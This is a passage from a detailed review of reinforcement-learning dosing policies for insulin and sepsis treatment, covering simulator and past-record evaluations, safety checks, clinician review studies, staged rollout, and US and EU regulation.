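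The researchers then compared the personalised policies with the standard formula over 90 simulated days.

| Virtual patients | Time in range, formula | Time in range, policy | Time below 70 mg/dL, formula | Time below 70 mg/dL, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 74.1% | 80.9% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Adolescents | 54.9% | 61.6% | 6.5% | 4.3% |

The gains are meaningful, but the policy had six months to adapt to each patient while the formula's settings stayed fixed, and a doctor would normally adjust those settings in that time. The results also leave out the training period, when an early drop in performance would have occurred. The policy learned slowly because it had only three or four meals a day to learn from, and Zhu and colleagues call the amount of data it needs a major limitation. They suggest stopping training earlier if six months is too long, though the policy would then perform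 somewhat worse.

In *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (2016), Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou updated each virtual patient's policy once a day. Each update changed the background insulin rate and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, based on how far glucose had been too high or too low the previous day. Low glucose counted ten times as much as high glucose. The virtual patients' glucose was in range 95.7% of the time when the program received inaccurate meal sizes, and 93.0% when their insulin sensitivity also varied during the day. It was below range 0.27% of the time in both tests.

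The daily change was the average of a learned suggestion and a cautious rule, plus random noise to explore other doses. The noise grew with the previous day's errors, so the program experimented most when glucose control was poor. Suppose a patient had a lot of low glucose, scored as 0.4 on the method's scale from 0 to 1. The rule would cut background insulin by 4%. If the learned suggestion is a 10% cut, the average is a 7% cut. By the paper's formula, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, giving a 22% chance that insulin would go up after a day of lows. The cautious rule can't prevent this because the program adds the noise afterwards. This does no harm to a virtual patient, but few doctors would allow it on a real one.

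### A digital twin and a simulated expert

*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a more general system that learns during use. It starts with a batch-constrained policy trained on old records. It simulates the next few steps with a "digital twin", a model that predicts how a patient's condition will change under each treatment. The reward is the estimated effect of a treatment compared with a cautious alternative.

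As patients arrive, the system uses five sets of Q-values to estimate the value of each treatment, and it sends a question to an expert when the estimates vary too much. For each treatment, it divides the standard deviation of the five values by the size of their average. It then takes the largest ratio, compresses it to a scale from 0 to 1, and sends the question if the result is above 0.2. Fixed rules also check vital signs and contraindications before any treatment goes ahead. After every 20 new expert answers, the system runs a short round of updates.

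A weakness of this measure of disagreement is that it depends on how large the values are, as well as how far apart they are. If the five values are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the ratio is about 0.16 and the system doesn't request input. If every value is 9 lower, the ratio is about 1.6 and the system requests input, although the values are no further apart.

Qin and colleagues tested the system entirely on synthetic patients. They generated 10,000 treatment histories with ten measurements and five possible treatments, and used a program as the expert. Partway through the online test, they made new patients about 22 years older to simulate a change in population. The system asked the expert for help in 13% of cases, compared with 15% for a standard Q-learning method and 21% for CQL. Every method passed all the safety checks.

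The online results cover questions, speed, safety checks and updates, but not patient outcomes. The gain in return that the paper reports comes from the offline comparison, where the system scored 37.7 and the next best method 37.5. The online test therefore shows that the parts work together quickly, but not that learning during use improved treatment. A perfect safety score means only that the recommendations passed the designers' rules.

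The lower rate of questions is hard to interpret too. If the stored answers came only from these questions, the system would have handled about 12,400 cases and CQL about 3,800, although the paper describes the patient sequence as identical. The first 1,000 cases, which came before the change in age, would then make up a much larger share of CQL's test.

### What health apps have done with real people

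These three dosing systems learned on virtual patients. Researchers have used online learning on real people in lower-risk settings, mainly to decide when a phone app should send a message, and Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials. In the Oralytics trial, a program decided twice a day whether to send each participant a message encouraging toothbrushing. It used pooled data to update one rule that applied to all participants, and it made its decisions with some randomness.

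That randomness makes the results much easier to analyse. If the program records that it had a 30% chance of sending a message, researchers don't have to estimate that probability from past behaviour. If the chance always stays between 20% and 80%, no single decision can have an importance weight above 5. A dosing program that chose randomly between 24 and 28 units could provide the same information, though the weights would still multiply over a long stay.

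Messaging is only partly comparable to dosing. Researchers can often treat each message as a separate decision using a contextual bandit, which assumes that an action affects only the immediate reward, so errors can't pass from one Q-value to the next. Long-acting insulin doesn't fit this approach because the effects of successive doses overlap. A hospital patient also can't remove a dose already given, whereas people can delete an app that sends badly timed messages.

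### Which doses can a program ethically try?

The usual ethical basis for randomising patients is equipoise, which means that informed clinicians are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. They might reasonably disagree about whether the man with pneumonia should get 24 or 28 units, but they would agree that 40 is too much. A program's uncertainty is a poor guide to equipoise because it is highest for doses with little data. Many of those doses are rare because doctors know they are dangerous, so an exploration method that favours uncertain doses could select ones that patients should never get.

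Randomising only among doses that the patient's doctor accepts avoids most of this danger. Doctors already differ in the doses they choose, so choosing randomly within that range may add little risk. But a doctor may have a good reason to prefer 24 units for this patient, so the doctor should be able to remove an option before the program chooses.

Equipoise can also disappear as results accumulate. Suppose it becomes clear that 28 units causes low glucose in 8% of patients and 24 units in 5%. If the program still gives 28 units to at least 20% of patients to keep learning, it causes about 0.6 extra cases of low glucose per 100 patients. Even if that number is small, the hospital is knowingly giving some patients a worse dose, so someone has to decide in advance when the randomising will stop.

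Patients should know that a program may choose their dose partly to learn from the result, and that its dosing rule may change during their stay. If the program uses what it learns from one patient to treat others, they should also know that later patients may benefit more than they do. Many people with severe sepsis are too ill to consent, which makes exploration harder to justify for them than for someone adjusting insulin at home. A relative may be able to consent for them, but would have to decide quickly and under stress.

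Small dose changes can add up, even if each one is acceptable. If a policy can either keep yesterday's dose or add 4 units each day, five increases in a row take a patient from 20 units to 40. A doctor who checks only the size of each change could approve all five, so the doctor has to approve the resulting dose as well.

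## Which safeguards and rules limit harm once a policy is in use?

A hospital can check a policy's recommendations before they reach the patient, whether the policy is fixed or still learning. Automated checks are good at stopping doses that are obviously too large, but much worse at catching an ordinary dose that is unsafe because of something important missing from the patient's records.

### One insulin dose through five checks

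Suppose a policy recommends 40 units of long-acting insulin for the man with pneumonia, who weighs 80 kg, received 20 units yesterday and has a fasting glucose of 190. The first check measures how far he is from the patients in the training records. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for measurements that tend to rise and fall together. For two measurements, its square is

D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

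Here z₁ and z₂ are how many standard deviations each measurement is from its average, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. Suppose fasting glucose in the records averages 145 with a standard deviation of 45, the previous day's dose averages 22 units with a standard deviation of 9, and the correlation is 0.5. The man's D² is then 1.7. If the measurements are normally distributed, 99% of patients have a D² below 9.2, so he passes.

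He passes because this check covers his condition, not the dose the policy now recommends. If he received the 40 units and woke with a glucose of 55, his D² would be 16 and the check would flag him, but only after the overdose. Neither number is extreme by itself, but the combination of a large dose and a low reading is very rare.

The second check limits the dose and how fast it can rise. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) identifies excessive doses and abrupt changes as typical failures of reinforcement learning in medicine. Suppose a policy recommends raising the dose for an 80 kg man from 20 units one day to 40 the next. A cap of 0.5 units per kilogram would allow this, but a 20% limit on daily increases would reduce the new dose to 24 units. The hospital should also alert someone to the original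 recommendation, because a policy that doubles a dose has probably gone wrong, and the reduced dose would hide the error.

The rule should also limit the total increase over several days, because small increases can add up. It should not restrict decreases. If the patient stopped eating while on 24 units and needed only 8, a 20% limit in both directions would prevent the dose from dropping below about 19.

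The third check estimates the chance of low glucose. Suppose a model predicts that his fasting glucose tomorrow will be 140 if he gets 24 units, with a standard deviation of 30. The chance of a reading below 70 is then about 1%, so he gets the dose. If the prediction for 40 units were 80, the chance would be 37%, and the hospital could withhold the dose. But if he has stopped eating and nobody has recorded it, his glucose on 24 units might actually average 85. His chance of a low reading would then be 31%, while the model's estimate would still be 1%.

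An insulin pump can repeat this check every few minutes. If glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 65 mg/dL in half an hour at that rate, so the pump can stop insulin now. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database *Product Classification* includes a type of controller that suspends and resumes insulin in this way. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic's version, which acts on predicted low glucose.

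Suspending insulin delivery can't remove insulin already in the body. In the earlier mealtime example, the standard formula gave 8 units and the policy's range allowed 17. If one unit lowers glucose by 35 mg/dL, the extra 9 units would lower it by 315 mg/dL. Pausing a background rate of 1 unit an hour for two hours would offset only 70 mg/dL of that drop, so the patient would need sugar. The man with pneumonia gets his whole daily dose in one injection, so the prediction is useful for him only before that injection.

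The fourth check is abstention, in which the system gives no recommendation when it is too uncertain. For example, Qin and colleagues' system defers to an expert when its five sets of Q-values disagree. However, all five may agree on 24 units for a man who isn't eating if none of their training records included meals.

Abstention can also make a ward look safer than it is if only the patients dosed by the policy are counted. Suppose the policy abstains for the most difficult 20% of patients, and 8% of them then have low glucose, compared with 2% of the rest. The rate is 2% among the patients the policy doses, but 3.2% across the ward.

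The last step is to return to a standard protocol. Qin and colleagues' system switches to a conservative treatment when a recommendation would break one of its fixed rules. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump has a simpler fallback. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin, according to the clearance summary republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

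A standard protocol isn't necessarily safer. The titration table that Wang and colleagues used for comparison would give the man 26 units, more than the limited policy's 24, and it doesn't account for meals either. The table also adjusts the previous dose, so if the policy had given him 40 units and he woke with a glucose of 85, it would leave him on 40. At 55, it would cut the dose only to 38. A hospital should therefore restart from a dose based on weight, such as the 16 to 20 units he would have received on admission.

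| Failure | First step likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| Someone enters his weight as 800 kg | Comparison with the training records |
| The policy doubles the dose overnight | Limit on increases |
| Small increases add up over several days | Low-glucose prediction, if the model is accurate |
| The models disagree about an unusual patient | Abstention |
| The glucose sensor stops sending data | Return to the standard protocol |
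| He has stopped eating and nobody recorded it | None, until his glucose falls |

### Why a limit on average harm can fail a patient

These checks leave the policy itself unchanged, so it may go on recommending doses that they block. Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into training instead. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

average total cost ≤ d

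where the cost might be 1 for each patient who has low glucose and d is the highest acceptable rate. A common way to do this is to maximise the return minus λ times the cost, and to raise λ for as long as the cost exceeds d. Suppose 28 units has a return of 8 and an 8% risk of low glucose, while 24 units has a return of 7.5 and a 5% risk. At λ = 10 the scores are 7.2 and 7.0, so the program chooses 28. At λ = 20 they are 6.4 and 6.5, and it chooses 24.

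*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) applies constraints to treatment because a reward based on an organ-failure score encourages treatments that bring patients closer to normal but can't guarantee that every state the patient passes through is safe.

A limit on the average rate has a similar weakness. Suppose the limit on low glucose is 4% of patients, and 90% of patients are sturdy and 10% are frail. If a policy causes low glucose in 1% of the sturdy patients and 30% of the frail ones, the overall rate is 3.9%. The policy meets the limit, so the constraint does not require any further reduction in the frail patients' risk.

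The hospital could set a separate limit for each group, but this works only for groups it can identify in the records, and it takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate among frail patients is below 4%, the hospital would need about 74 of them without a case. With ten frail patients a month, that would take over seven months. Even a limit that holds for each training patient may not hold for new ones, as Kwon and colleagues found with virtual patients.

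Someone also has to define the cost function. Fang and colleagues consider this inherently difficult in healthcare, so they infer the constraints from records of expert treatment. Because real records rarely contain unsafe treatment, they use a model of the patient to generate examples of it. Inferring the constraints saves doctors from writing down every rule they follow, but the inferred rules will probably include some of the doctors' habits and may forbid doses that are unusual but safe.

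### Offering a choice of doses

Several doses can be almost equally good, and a doctor may prefer one of them for reasons the reward doesn't include, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a method that recommends a set of doses for the doctor to choose from.

Suppose the Q-values are 8.0 for 24 units, 7.8 for 26, 7.5 for 28 and 4.0 for 40. With a margin of 5%, the system offers the doses with a Q-value of at least 7.6, which are 24 and 26 units. With a margin of 10%, it also offers 28. Tang and colleagues use a percentage because a fixed margin can be far too wide for very sick patients. A fixed margin of 0.5 is about 6% of a Q-value of 8, but half of a Q-value of 1.

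Small losses can compound over a hospital stay. Suppose the only reward is for survival at the end, and the doctor chooses an option whose value is 5% below that of the best one every day for nine days. The patient's chance of survival is then 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what it could have been. Ordinary Q-values don't reflect this cumulative loss because they are calculated as if every later choice will be the best one.

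Tang and colleagues instead assume that the doctor will always choose the worst option on offer:

V(*s*) = the lowest Q(*s*, *a*) among the offered doses

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ × average V(*s′*)

The system offers a dose only if this pessimistic Q-value is at least (1 − ζ) times the best achievable value, where ζ (zeta) is the margin. The total loss then stays within 5%, whichever of the offered doses the doctor picks. The program first estimates the best achievable values with ordinary Q-learning, then learns the pessimistic ones with a similar update that uses the lowest Q-value among the doses offered in the next state instead of the highest.

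They prove that such a policy exists and is unique if patients can't return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Including the day of the stay in the state would satisfy the first condition. The second is hard to meet for insulin dosing, because low glucose usually earns a negative reward. Adding 10 to every value would make them all positive, but it would also raise a 5% margin on a value of 8 from 0.4 to 0.9, which would allow worse doses.

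The guarantee also depends on accurate Q-values. If the Q-value for 40 units is too high, the system may offer 40 as one of several reasonable choices. A doctor who knows that the man isn't eating needs to give 8 units, which isn't on the list. A longer list may also make bad advice harder to reject, as the 2026 experiment with critical care physicians suggested.

### How well do doctors catch an unsafe dose?

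Human review is a natural safeguard because doctors can notice things that automated checks miss, such as an untouched breakfast tray. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable this review is. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials.

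The doctors chose doses of fluids and a blood-pressure drug, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system, although the researchers had written it. Each doctor saw six recommendations, including two unsafe ones with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors could then change their prescriptions, and they said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose.

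The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose if one was available in time. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% versus 28%).

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors, only 5% of the group, then agreed to let through an unsafe dose they had decided to stop. But colleagues' opinions could matter more on a ward where everyone is used to the system.

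*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the same doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation, not on the four explanations shown with it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanations. Festor and colleagues also found that doctors didn't check the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, so the doctors seem to have recognised a bad dose without investigating its cause.

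The 83% figure is probably too high for a real ward. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and all the unsafe ones were extreme. The doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. Someone who has approved 200 sensible doses in a row may check the next one less carefully, and 28 units for a patient who needs 20 is harder to spot than a drastic overdose.

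Even at the experiment's rates, doctors would mostly be stopping safe recommendations if unsafe ones were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe. The doctors would stop 83 of those and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. The other 17 unsafe doses would reach patients, and only about 1 in 36 interventions would stop an unsafe dose. Doctors might reasonably conclude that their objections are usually unnecessary and object less often.

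Automated checks and human review tend to miss the same unsafe doses. The checks remove the most extreme doses, which are also the easiest for a doctor to recognise, so doctors would catch a smaller share of those that remain. If the checks stop 90% of unsafe doses and doctors would stop 83% without the checks, more than 1.7% (10% × 17%) would get through both.

### Introducing a policy in stages

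Tests on past data can't show how staff will respond to a system. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it. A hospital can limit this danger by giving a policy more influence only as evidence accumulates.

During silent running, the policy makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. This can reveal missing data, wrong units and doses outside the limits. For example, if the policy makes one recommendation a day for each of 25 patients over two weeks, and none of the 350 recommendations breaks the dose limits, the true rate of violations is below 0.9% with 95% confidence, provided the recommendations are independent. Since patients get their doctors' doses, silent running can't show whether the policy's doses would have worked better.

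The next stage is confirmed advice, where a doctor approves or changes each dose. This is the first stage at which researchers can measure benefit, preferably by randomly assigning some patients or wards to the system. How often doctors accept the advice matters when interpreting the insulin trials, because a trial barely tests a policy if doctors usually reject its advice.

If this goes well, the hospital might automate only the easiest decisions. For example, the program could change a dose by up to 10% for a patient who resembles those in the training records and has had no recent low reading, while a doctor still confirms every other dose. This removes a safeguard, so good results while doctors confirmed every dose are not enough to justify it. The hospital should also count the harmful doses that doctors stopped.

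A stopping rule sets out in advance what would end the trial or return it to an earlier stage. Suppose the usual rate of low glucose is 3%, and the hospital will stop the trial if at least 8 of the first 100 patients have it. If the policy doesn't change the rate, the chance of stopping unnecessarily is about 1%. If the policy triples the rate to 9%, the chance of stopping is 69%, so the trial would continue despite the harm nearly a third of the time. Severe low glucose needs a stricter rule, such as a pause and review after any case that the policy may have caused.

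A policy that keeps learning may change between stages. A hospital could run each update silently beside the old version, compare their doses for the same patients, and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. The hospital should also keep monitoring for drift after the last stage.

### US rules for changing software

In the United States, the main route for planned updates is a predetermined change control plan, described in the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An approved plan lets a manufacturer update AI software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

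The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. For a dosing policy, it could allow retraining every six months on new patient records, provided each version passes the same tests and keeps the same dose limits. Starting to dose children would be a much larger change. A policy that updates after every dose would be hard to fit into such a plan because there would be no time to test each version before the next patient.

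Automated insulin controllers have their own requirements. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers devices that calculate drug doses from glucose and other measurements and command a connected pump to deliver them. It followed a 2019 application for Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ algorithm. The classification does not cover software that only advises a doctor about an injection.

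The manufacturer must provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and uses, and must show that intended users can operate the device safely. The device must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump or receives data outside the specified range. It must also record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and connection failures so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. If the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must collect data after the device goes on sale to confirm that it is safe in everyday use and to watch for rare harms.

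These rules require a safe way to update the software, but they contain no clause on controllers that learn during use. It is unclear whether any approved dosing device updates a shared policy from its users' results. The summary with the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025) for the Omnipod 5 algorithm describes insulin delivery based on recent sensor readings, but this description doesn't establish whether one user's results ever change the dosing rule for others. Adapting to a single user's insulin needs is different because it does not change other users' doses.

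### EU rules and the 2028 date

In the European Union, a dosing system must comply with medical-device law and, in time, with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Medical-device law requires independent assessment of higher-risk devices, and manufacturers may need approval for changes that could affect safety. The AI Act adds requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

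The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of such products. Medical devices that need an independent assessment belong to the second group, so the later date applies to most dosing systems.

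Some manufacturers had questioned whether the high-risk duties should apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 settled the matter. The July regulation moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the duties don't apply directly, but it did not move medical devices.

Systems already on the market by August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a manufacturer could avoid the new duties by leaving an old policy unchanged. A policy that keeps learning could lose its exemption, depending on which updates count as significant.

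The AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. The Act also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will affect its later inputs. In dosing, this can happen when a hospital retrains a policy on records that the policy has influenced.

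Many details are still undecided. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can avoid duplicate work. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, when the briefing was updated.

The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could also change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical-device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal but added changes, as RAPS reported in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If lawmakers moved medical devices to the same part of the list as machinery, most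 of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to dosing systems.

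## How well do learned insulin policies do in simulators and on past records?

Most of the evidence for learned insulin policies comes from virtual patients and past patient records. In the most thorough simulator test, a learned policy kept glucose in range about 53 minutes a day longer than a standard pump controller did, without increasing low glucose. Some later studies report much higher time in range, but they used easier tests or weaker comparators.

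### Thirty virtual patients

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) set the early benchmark, using all 30 virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children). The policies controlled only background insulin, which they could adjust every three minutes. A standard formula set mealtime doses.

The researchers compared the policies mainly with a PID controller, a conventional method that many insulin pumps use. It sets the dose according to how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. They tuned the controller for each patient, then added random variation to its doses and a 10% error to the carbohydrate counts, and recorded the results. Each policy learned from 100,000 records of one patient, covering 208 days.

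They compared three conservative methods with the controller and with a method that learned online on the virtual patients.

| Method | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Tests that ended in extreme glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| TD3 with behaviour cloning | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
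| Online learning | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

"Extreme" here means below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL, which no patient would be likely to survive.

TD3 with behaviour cloning did best overall. In children, it raised time in range from 54.2% to 60.1% and cut time below range from 1.7% to 0.3%. In adolescents, time in range rose by only 1.4 points. In adults, it reached 70.0%, about the level that guidelines recommend. The three age groups are equal in size, so their averages should match the overall figures, but they are just over a point lower. The lead over the controller is about the same either way.

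CQL did worse than the controller whose records it learned from. It was probably too sparing with insulin, since it had the least low glucose of all. The researchers used the settings each method's developers had published, because tuning them would have meant trying out doses on the patient. This is realistic, but CQL might have done much better with better settings.

The online method did poorly partly because the test was stricter. Earlier studies had used the version that performed best at any point in training, while Emerson and colleagues used the final version, as a system that keeps learning on a patient would have to. In one of those earlier studies, almost half the test runs ended in extreme glucose levels when the final version was used instead.

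The learned policies took recent carbohydrate intake as an input, but the PID controller didn't. Emerson and colleagues accept that this extra information may explain some of the policies' 3.7-point lead.

### Wrong boluses, irregular meals and missing readings

The researchers also tested TD3 with behaviour cloning under harder conditions. In one test, the virtual patients took mealtime insulin for 40% more carbohydrate than they ate, an error of a size that is common in real life. Time below range was 0.6 percentage points lower with the policy than with the controller. Time in range rose with both as the overdoses grew, because the extra insulin flattened the peaks after meals. The usual mealtime doses may therefore have been rather small, which would have given the policies more room to improve glucose control.

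When meal times varied with a standard deviation of up to an hour, the policy stayed at least 3.7 points ahead. It also stayed ahead when the sensor gave false low readings, as happens when someone lies on it.

Missing readings reduced the policy's performance more. When the sensor stopped recording for up to 30 minutes once or twice a day, the policy's time in range fell by 7.3 points. The simulation replaced each missing value with 144 mg/dL, the controller's target, so the policy couldn't distinguish a lost signal from ideal glucose. The policy still did better than the controller, which had the same problem.

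The policy needed about 100 days of data to beat the controller, and did badly with about 21. The quality of the dosing in the data also mattered. Emerson and colleagues repeated the training with records from a poorly tuned controller, the 20th best of those they had tried. The policy improved on that controller, raising time in range by 3.9 percentage points and reducing time below range by 4.7 points. But its time in range was 13.2 points lower than that of a policy trained on the best controller's records, and its time below range was 8.1 points higher. That difference alone is twice the recommended maximum of 4% for time below range. The records of people with poor insulin settings, who have the most to gain from a better policy, are therefore the least suitable for training one.

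### What the simulator leaves out

The simulator leaves out illness, stress and exercise, so tests in it can't reveal doses that are dangerous only under those conditions. Suppose one unit of insulin normally lowers a woman's glucose by 35 mg/dL, but by 50 after a long run. If her glucose is 190, a correction of 3 units would bring it to 85 on a normal day, but to a dangerously low 40 after the run.

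Virtual patients also don't forget a mealtime dose, take one twice or eat sweets because they feel shaky. Researchers can add some problems like these, as Emerson and colleagues did with miscounted meals and sensor faults, but only those they think of, and often in simplified form. For example, Emerson and colleagues' simulated sensors gave false low readings at random times, whereas real sensors give them most often at night.

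Testing a policy on the same simulator it was trained on overstates its performance, because nothing changes between training and testing. In the benchmark, each policy learned from one virtual patient and then treated that same patient, whose body followed the same equations throughout. A real person's need for insulin can change considerably in the seven months it would take to collect the training data. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, policies lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range on unfamiliar virtual patients, more than twice the lead over PID control that Emerson and colleagues found. A PID controller would probably do worse on unfamiliar patients too if nobody retuned it, so the learned policy might keep its lead, but a test on the training patients can't show whether it would.

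Statistical significance also means less in a simulator. The policy's lead over the controller had a p-value below 0.001, so luck with meals and sensor noise is unlikely to explain it. But running the simulator for longer would lower the p-value further without making the simulator's equations more accurate.

### High scores and weak comparators

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, November 2025) reported 87.9% time in range for a system called TSODE. The system trains on virtual adults for 30 simulated days, not on past records, and then goes through a 14-day test. Before giving a dose, it forecasts glucose for the next half hour. It reduces or cancels the dose if the forecast average could fall below 120 mg/dL or glucose could drop too fast. It skips this check when glucose is high and rising.

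The virtual adults spent 6.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or 88 minutes a day. That exceeds the 4% limit and is about 30 times the figure for the best policy in the earlier benchmark. The result looks safe only when compared with the alternatives tested in the same study. The study's PID controller left patients below 70 mg/dL for 16% of the time, while the one that Emerson and colleagues tuned did so for 0.4%. One likely reason is that the study's PID controller aimed for 120 mg/dL, while Emerson's aimed for 144.

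The test covered only three virtual adults, who ate the same four meals at the same times every day. For one of them, the paper's text gives 88.9% of time in range and 3.8% below it, but its table gives 91.3% and 1.7%.

*Deep reinforcement learning for Type 1 Diabetes* (Morandin, 2025) reports 69.3% time in range for a controller that combines two learned policies, compared with 61.7% for a single policy. This supports using two policies, but a comparison with a well-tuned pump would be more useful to patients.

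### Virtual patients built from real records

Training on real records avoids some of the simulator's simplifications, but researchers then need another way to judge the doses. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) warn in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* that a policy developed on a simulator can overfit to it. They instead trained on data from real patients and used off-policy evaluation to judge the policy.

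In the same year, Zhu and colleagues, who had earlier developed the mealtime insulin adviser, used both a simulator and past records. Like Emerson and colleagues, they used TD3 with behaviour cloning to control background insulin. On 20 virtual patients, the learned policy increased time in range and reduced both high and low glucose. They also checked fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) against the true results in the simulator, and FQE ranked policies in nearly the right order. They then applied FQE to the records of the 12 people in the Ohio dataset, and it predicted an improvement for each person.

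Checking the evaluation method first is a strength of this design, but FQE can rank policies correctly and still overestimate how well they all perform. It may also do worse on real records than on tidy simulated ones, since averaging the data was enough to make its results misleading in the simulated trial by Frost and colleagues.

In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026) built a separate mathematical model of each of six Ohio patients. The models used heart rate to estimate exercise, which the standard simulator leaves out. They then trained insulin policies on each patient's records using two conservative methods, and both methods increased time in range on all six models.

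The researchers tested these models on the same month of data they had fitted them to, which made the task easy. They also let the models' parameters change over the month, which helps a model match past readings but doesn't ensure that it predicts the effect of a different dose. The policies could give insulin at up to twice the highest recorded rate, beyond the range of the models' data, but they rarely went that high. The researchers trained the policies for 10,000 rounds and kept the version with the highest reward, a choice nobody could make safely on a patient. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on preventing low glucose is weaker, because only one of the six people had much of it.

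*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulator's equations with a neural network. For each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, the researchers trained a network to predict glucose over the next hour, then used it as the virtual patient. Once an hour, the policy could recommend 2 to 15 units of insulin, 5 to 50 g of carbohydrate, or nothing. The best method, a combination of CQL and behaviour cloning, reached 85.5% time in range. This result assumes that people follow every recommendation, which few would do for long if some came in the middle of the night.

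The policy was trained and tested on the same network, so it could exploit the network's errors and still score well. The network is especially likely to underestimate how far insulin lowers glucose. People usually take insulin when they eat, so their records often show a dose just before a rise in glucose. If the network doesn't fully separate the effects of insulin and food, large doses will look safer than they are.

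### A mean glucose of 80

In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (June 2026), Taku, Gupta and Singhal trained a Q-learning network on data from the 12 Ohio patients. The abstract reports a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL as a sign of effective control. This headline result needs checking because the mean, though inside the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, is only 10 above the lower limit.

If 80 really were the mean, the policy would be dangerous. The paper also reports 64.06% time in range, which leaves 35.94% outside it. If all the readings outside the range had been high, the mean would have been at least

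0.6406 × 70 + 0.3594 × 180 ≈ 110

so many of them must have been low. Assuming that no reading was under 40, the lowest the researchers accepted from the sensor, a mean of 80 requires at least 21% of the time below 70. That is about five hours a day, when the recommended maximum is just under one.

The body of the paper describes the 80.06 as the glucose in a single simulated state, at noon, an hour after both a meal and an insulin dose. It is therefore probably one reading, which is very weak evidence about the policy. Nor is the reading reassuring, because much of that dose had yet to act; according to the paper, rapid-acting insulin peaks after 90 to 120 minutes. The program still gave this state the maximum reward of 10.

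The 64% time in range is also weak evidence for the policy. The paper's comparison network, which forecasts glucose but chooses no doses, scored 62.1%. Prioleau and colleagues calculated that the patients' own logged readings were in range 63.2% of the time. All three figures probably reflect mainly the patients' own dosing. The researchers also trained the policy for only 10 rounds and plan at least 300 in future work.

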